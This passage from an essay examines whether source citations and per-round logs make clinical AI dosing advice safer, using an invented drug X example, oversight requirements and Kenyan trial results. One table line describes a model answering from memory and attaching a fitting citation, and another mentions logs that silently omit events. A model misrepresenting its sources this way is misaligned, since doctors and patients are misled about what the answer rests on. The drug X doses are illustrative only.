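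A doctor is responsible for each individual patient, but reliability is measured across many answers. If dose-AI is right 99 times in 100, it is reasonable to trust it, but the doctor can't tell from that rate whether this patient is the exception. Inspecting the evidence might help them tell. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it later. At a minimum, they expect doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. In a retrieval system, the input includes the retrieved passages, so this minimum seems to require some access to them.

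Chan adds that doctors owe patients an explanation. A patient who asks why the dose is half the usual one deserves an answer about kidneys and drug X, not the software's accuracy rate. The answer may also affect the treatment, because patients are more likely to keep taking an unpleasant drug if a doctor has answered their questions. However, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, includes the argument that clinicians may not need the AI to explain each recommendation in detail if they are satisfied that it is accurate and reliable.

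### The expert who looks it up

Chan also gives the clearest example of how people can catch an error without the system's own evidence. Chan argues that doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its suggestions independently. A spellchecker works this way, since it can point out a mistake without giving a reason, and the writer can then see that the word is wrong.

Suppose the drug X system answers "10 mg" and gives no source. A careful doctor opens the guideline publisher's website, finds the 2025 revision and prescribes 5 mg. The doctor has caught the error without any evidence from the system. A citation to the 2019 guideline might have made the doctor less likely to catch it, because the doctor could have read the cited sentence and looked no further.

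Catching a plausible error requires adequate evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to come from the AI. An independent check is practical for a single dose listed in a well-known reference work, but much less so for an answer that combines forty studies, where it might take as long as doing the research without the AI. Chan would not allow doctors to use a black box in such a case unless the patient's situation is so bad that the possible benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

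Looking up the dose also doesn't explain why the system got it wrong. The doctor would know that 10 mg was too much, but not whether the index lacked the revision, the search missed it or the harness discarded it. Without knowing the cause, the hospital could switch the system off but couldn't reliably repair it.

### What still requires evidence or a log?

Whether a hospital needs the two properties depends on what it is trying to do.

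| Purpose | Readable evidence | Per-round log |
|---|---|---|
| Keep average errors low on a narrow, stable task | Not necessary if repeated tests show good results | Not necessary |
| Catch a plausible error in one answer | Necessary unless the user can look up the answer elsewhere in time | Not necessary |
| Explain a decision to a patient or a court | Some source is necessary, though not always the system's own | Necessary if the question is how the system reached its answer |
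| Find the step that failed | Necessary, including the exact text the model received | Necessary |
| Find other patients who received the same bad advice | A recorded source and version are necessary | Necessary unless another record links answers to sources |

Once the hospital learns of the 2025 revision, it can search its logs for every answer that relied on the 2019 guideline. It can then identify and contact the patients whose clearance was between 25 and 30, which it couldn't do using accuracy tests.

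The argument that these properties are necessary doesn't hold for all AI tools, but it holds for open-ended expert questions when readers can't easily check the answer elsewhere. It is stronger for logs than for displayed evidence, because a doctor can often find another copy of a guideline, but nobody can look up a search that the system didn't record.

### Harm despite readable evidence and a complete log

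The original drug X run shows that the two properties don't guarantee safety. The run has both, since the doctor can read the exact sentence from the guideline and the log records both rounds accurately, but the patient still receives twice the correct dose.

Several other conditions have to hold as well, and each can fail on its own.

| Further condition | How it could fail with drug X |
|---|---|
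| The sources are true and current | The system quotes the 2019 guideline correctly, but its threshold is out of date |
| The search covers what the answer needs | The system misses a safety notice about another medicine the patient takes |
| The evidence supports the answer | The answer gives 7 mg, and nobody compares it with the cited sentence |
| The model uses the evidence it cites | The model answers from memory and attaches a citation that fits |
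| The log is truthful | The harness discards the revision and leaves it out of an otherwise detailed log |
| The reader has time and skill | The doctor has a minute to decide and has never prescribed drug X |
| Someone can act on a problem | A pharmacist reports the old guideline, but nobody is responsible for updating the index |

All of these failures are plausible. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the retrieved passages covered only a third of the facts the answers needed, and *Hearsay* found deployed software that silently left events out of its logs. How much each condition matters depends on the case. Whether the model used the cited guideline, for instance, matters more to someone repairing the system than to a doctor who has read that guideline and knows it is current.

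Meeting all seven conditions wouldn't guarantee the right dose. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and the patient's real clearance is 60, the answer could be wrong even if every document and every step of the search were correct.

The conditions about people are the easiest to neglect, because a developer can't satisfy them with software alone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four requirements for anyone who supervises an AI system:

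- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose that action and carry it out, which is hard if the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

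Readable evidence and logs mainly help with epistemic access, and they provide only part of it. A pharmacist may know that the guideline is outdated but lack the authority to stop a prescription. Another may have that authority but want to clear 200 alerts before their shift ends.

People who lack power may also feel that they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions don't show that powerless reviewers miss more errors, but they give a hospital another reason not to assign people to checks whose results they can't act on.

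### How many errors does inspection catch?

An invented example shows how the losses add up. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 12 percent wrong. Readers inspect the evidence for half of the answers. Of the errors in that half, 60 percent are visible in the evidence, and readers notice half of those.

| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| In total | 120 |
| Among the inspected answers | 60 |
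| Visible in the evidence | 36 |
| Noticed by the reader | 18 |

Readers catch 18 of the 120 errors, or 15 percent. The other 102 wrong answers, 10.2 percent of all answers, remain uncaught. With *w* for the share of wrong answers, *i* for the share inspected, *v* for the share of errors visible and *n* for the share noticed, the calculation is:

Wrong and uncaught = w × (1 − i × v × n) = 0.12 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.102

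If readers inspected every answer, the share of answers with undetected errors would fall to 8.4 percent. If they also noticed every visible error, 4.8 percent would remain, because the evidence contains no sign of those errors. The drug X answer has an error of this kind. Reducing wrong answers from 12 to 10 percent, with no change in how people read, would lower the share with undetected errors to 8.5 percent. That is almost as good as persuading readers to inspect twice as many answers, and it may be easier.

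Of the same 500 inspected answers, 482 pass, and 42 of those are wrong. Passing inspection lowers the risk of error only from 12 percent to 8.7 percent, so a doctor who treats a checked citation as proof that the answer is correct is overconfident.

The calculation assumes that readers inspect right and wrong answers equally often and correct every error they notice. Doctors might catch more errors than this if they concentrate on answers that surprise them, or fewer if they check only simple ones.

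*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya where staff could ask a language model for advice, and they judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases. Clinicians had adopted it fully in 25 of these, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result.

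The clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62 percent of all cases, so they may simply have ignored some of the harmful advice along with much of the good advice. The results therefore don't show that they caught 42 percent of the harmful advice. A hospital that wants to know how well its staff detect errors also has to measure how often they reject good advice.

### When does visible evidence make use less safe?

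Showing evidence can do more harm than good if it replaces a better check. In the invented example, suppose doctors who see no sources look up 20 percent of answers in an independent reference, and this reveals 90 percent of the errors in those answers. They therefore catch 18 percent of all errors. If the hospital adds citations and the doctors read those instead, they catch 15 percent. With these figures, citations make use less safe whenever they replace independent checks of more than one answer in six.

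Even a careful doctor could accept a wrong answer after opening a real guideline and finding the cited sentence, because doing so gives some reason to feel that the check is complete. In the test with CORA, physicians who thought a citation supported the system's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

Readers can also reject correct answers. In the example, they inspect 440 correct answers. If they misread the evidence for 5 percent of these and choose a wrong dose instead, they introduce 22 errors while catching only 18.

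Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might offer some protection against excessive trust, since clinicians who can examine the basis for a recommendation are more accountable for following it. They leave the question open, and the answer probably depends on the design. A citation with a visible date and a link to the current version encourages readers to check further, while a row of small numbers after a sentence may only make the sentence look well researched.

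Organisations, like individual readers, can trust a weak system because it has citations and an audit trail. Sterz and colleagues note a common criticism that human oversight may serve to legitimise imperfect systems. If managers approve a weak system for high-risk decisions because of these features, patients may be worse off than if the system had lacked them and been rejected.

### What do outcome tests and monitoring add?

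A hospital can find out whether a system helps only by measuring what happens when people use it. *Actions with Receipts* recommends separately measuring the integrity of the sources, how well they support a claim, and how useful the system is for its task. A system with a perfect integrity score can still fail on the other two. An organisation also has to test usefulness with the model, tools and budget it will actually use.

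Such tests are still uncommon. None of the 11 studies that Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed followed a model's use in actual care. The only retrieval system among them was a chatbot for people caring for relatives with dementia. Users rated it easier to use than ordinary ChatGPT (83.8 versus 72.5 out of 100), but retrieval didn't make it more accurate. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of a broader range of tools, found results for patients in only 5 of 11 studies.

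One of the largest trials so far took place in the same network of Kenyan clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

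Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had used the AI. A study that assessed only those notes would have reported a clear success, so better documentation isn't sufficient evidence of better health.

The trial also shows that good advice isn't enough if people don't use it well. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow it justified in only 284.

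Neither Kenyan study tested whether showing sources helps. To find out, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to use the same system with sources, without sources, or with sources and a prompt to look for newer ones, then compare the treatment their patients received.

Outcome trials are poor at detecting rare harms. A dosing error that affects one drug and a narrow range of kidney function would not show up in the average result. According to an estimate cited in the Kenyan study, finding modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the system might have changed several times before such a large trial ended.

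Hospitals therefore need to keep checking a system after they adopt it. They can regularly ask it questions with known answers, especially after a change to the model or the index. They can also have pharmacists answer a random sample of real questions without seeing the system's responses. Theunissen and Browning argue that the people who rely on a system should also know how its makers tested it, which patients and settings it suits, and who is responsible for keeping it accurate. The hospital must share that responsibility because the developer may never see the patients.

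Tracking patients' outcomes can also reveal an error that nobody has documented. Suppose the hospital noticed unusually many side effects in patients with a clearance between 25 and 30 before anyone had revised the drug X guideline. Every citation for 10 mg would still be accurate and current. The log would help staff find the patients who had received that advice, and the pattern in their outcomes would be a reason to question the threshold.
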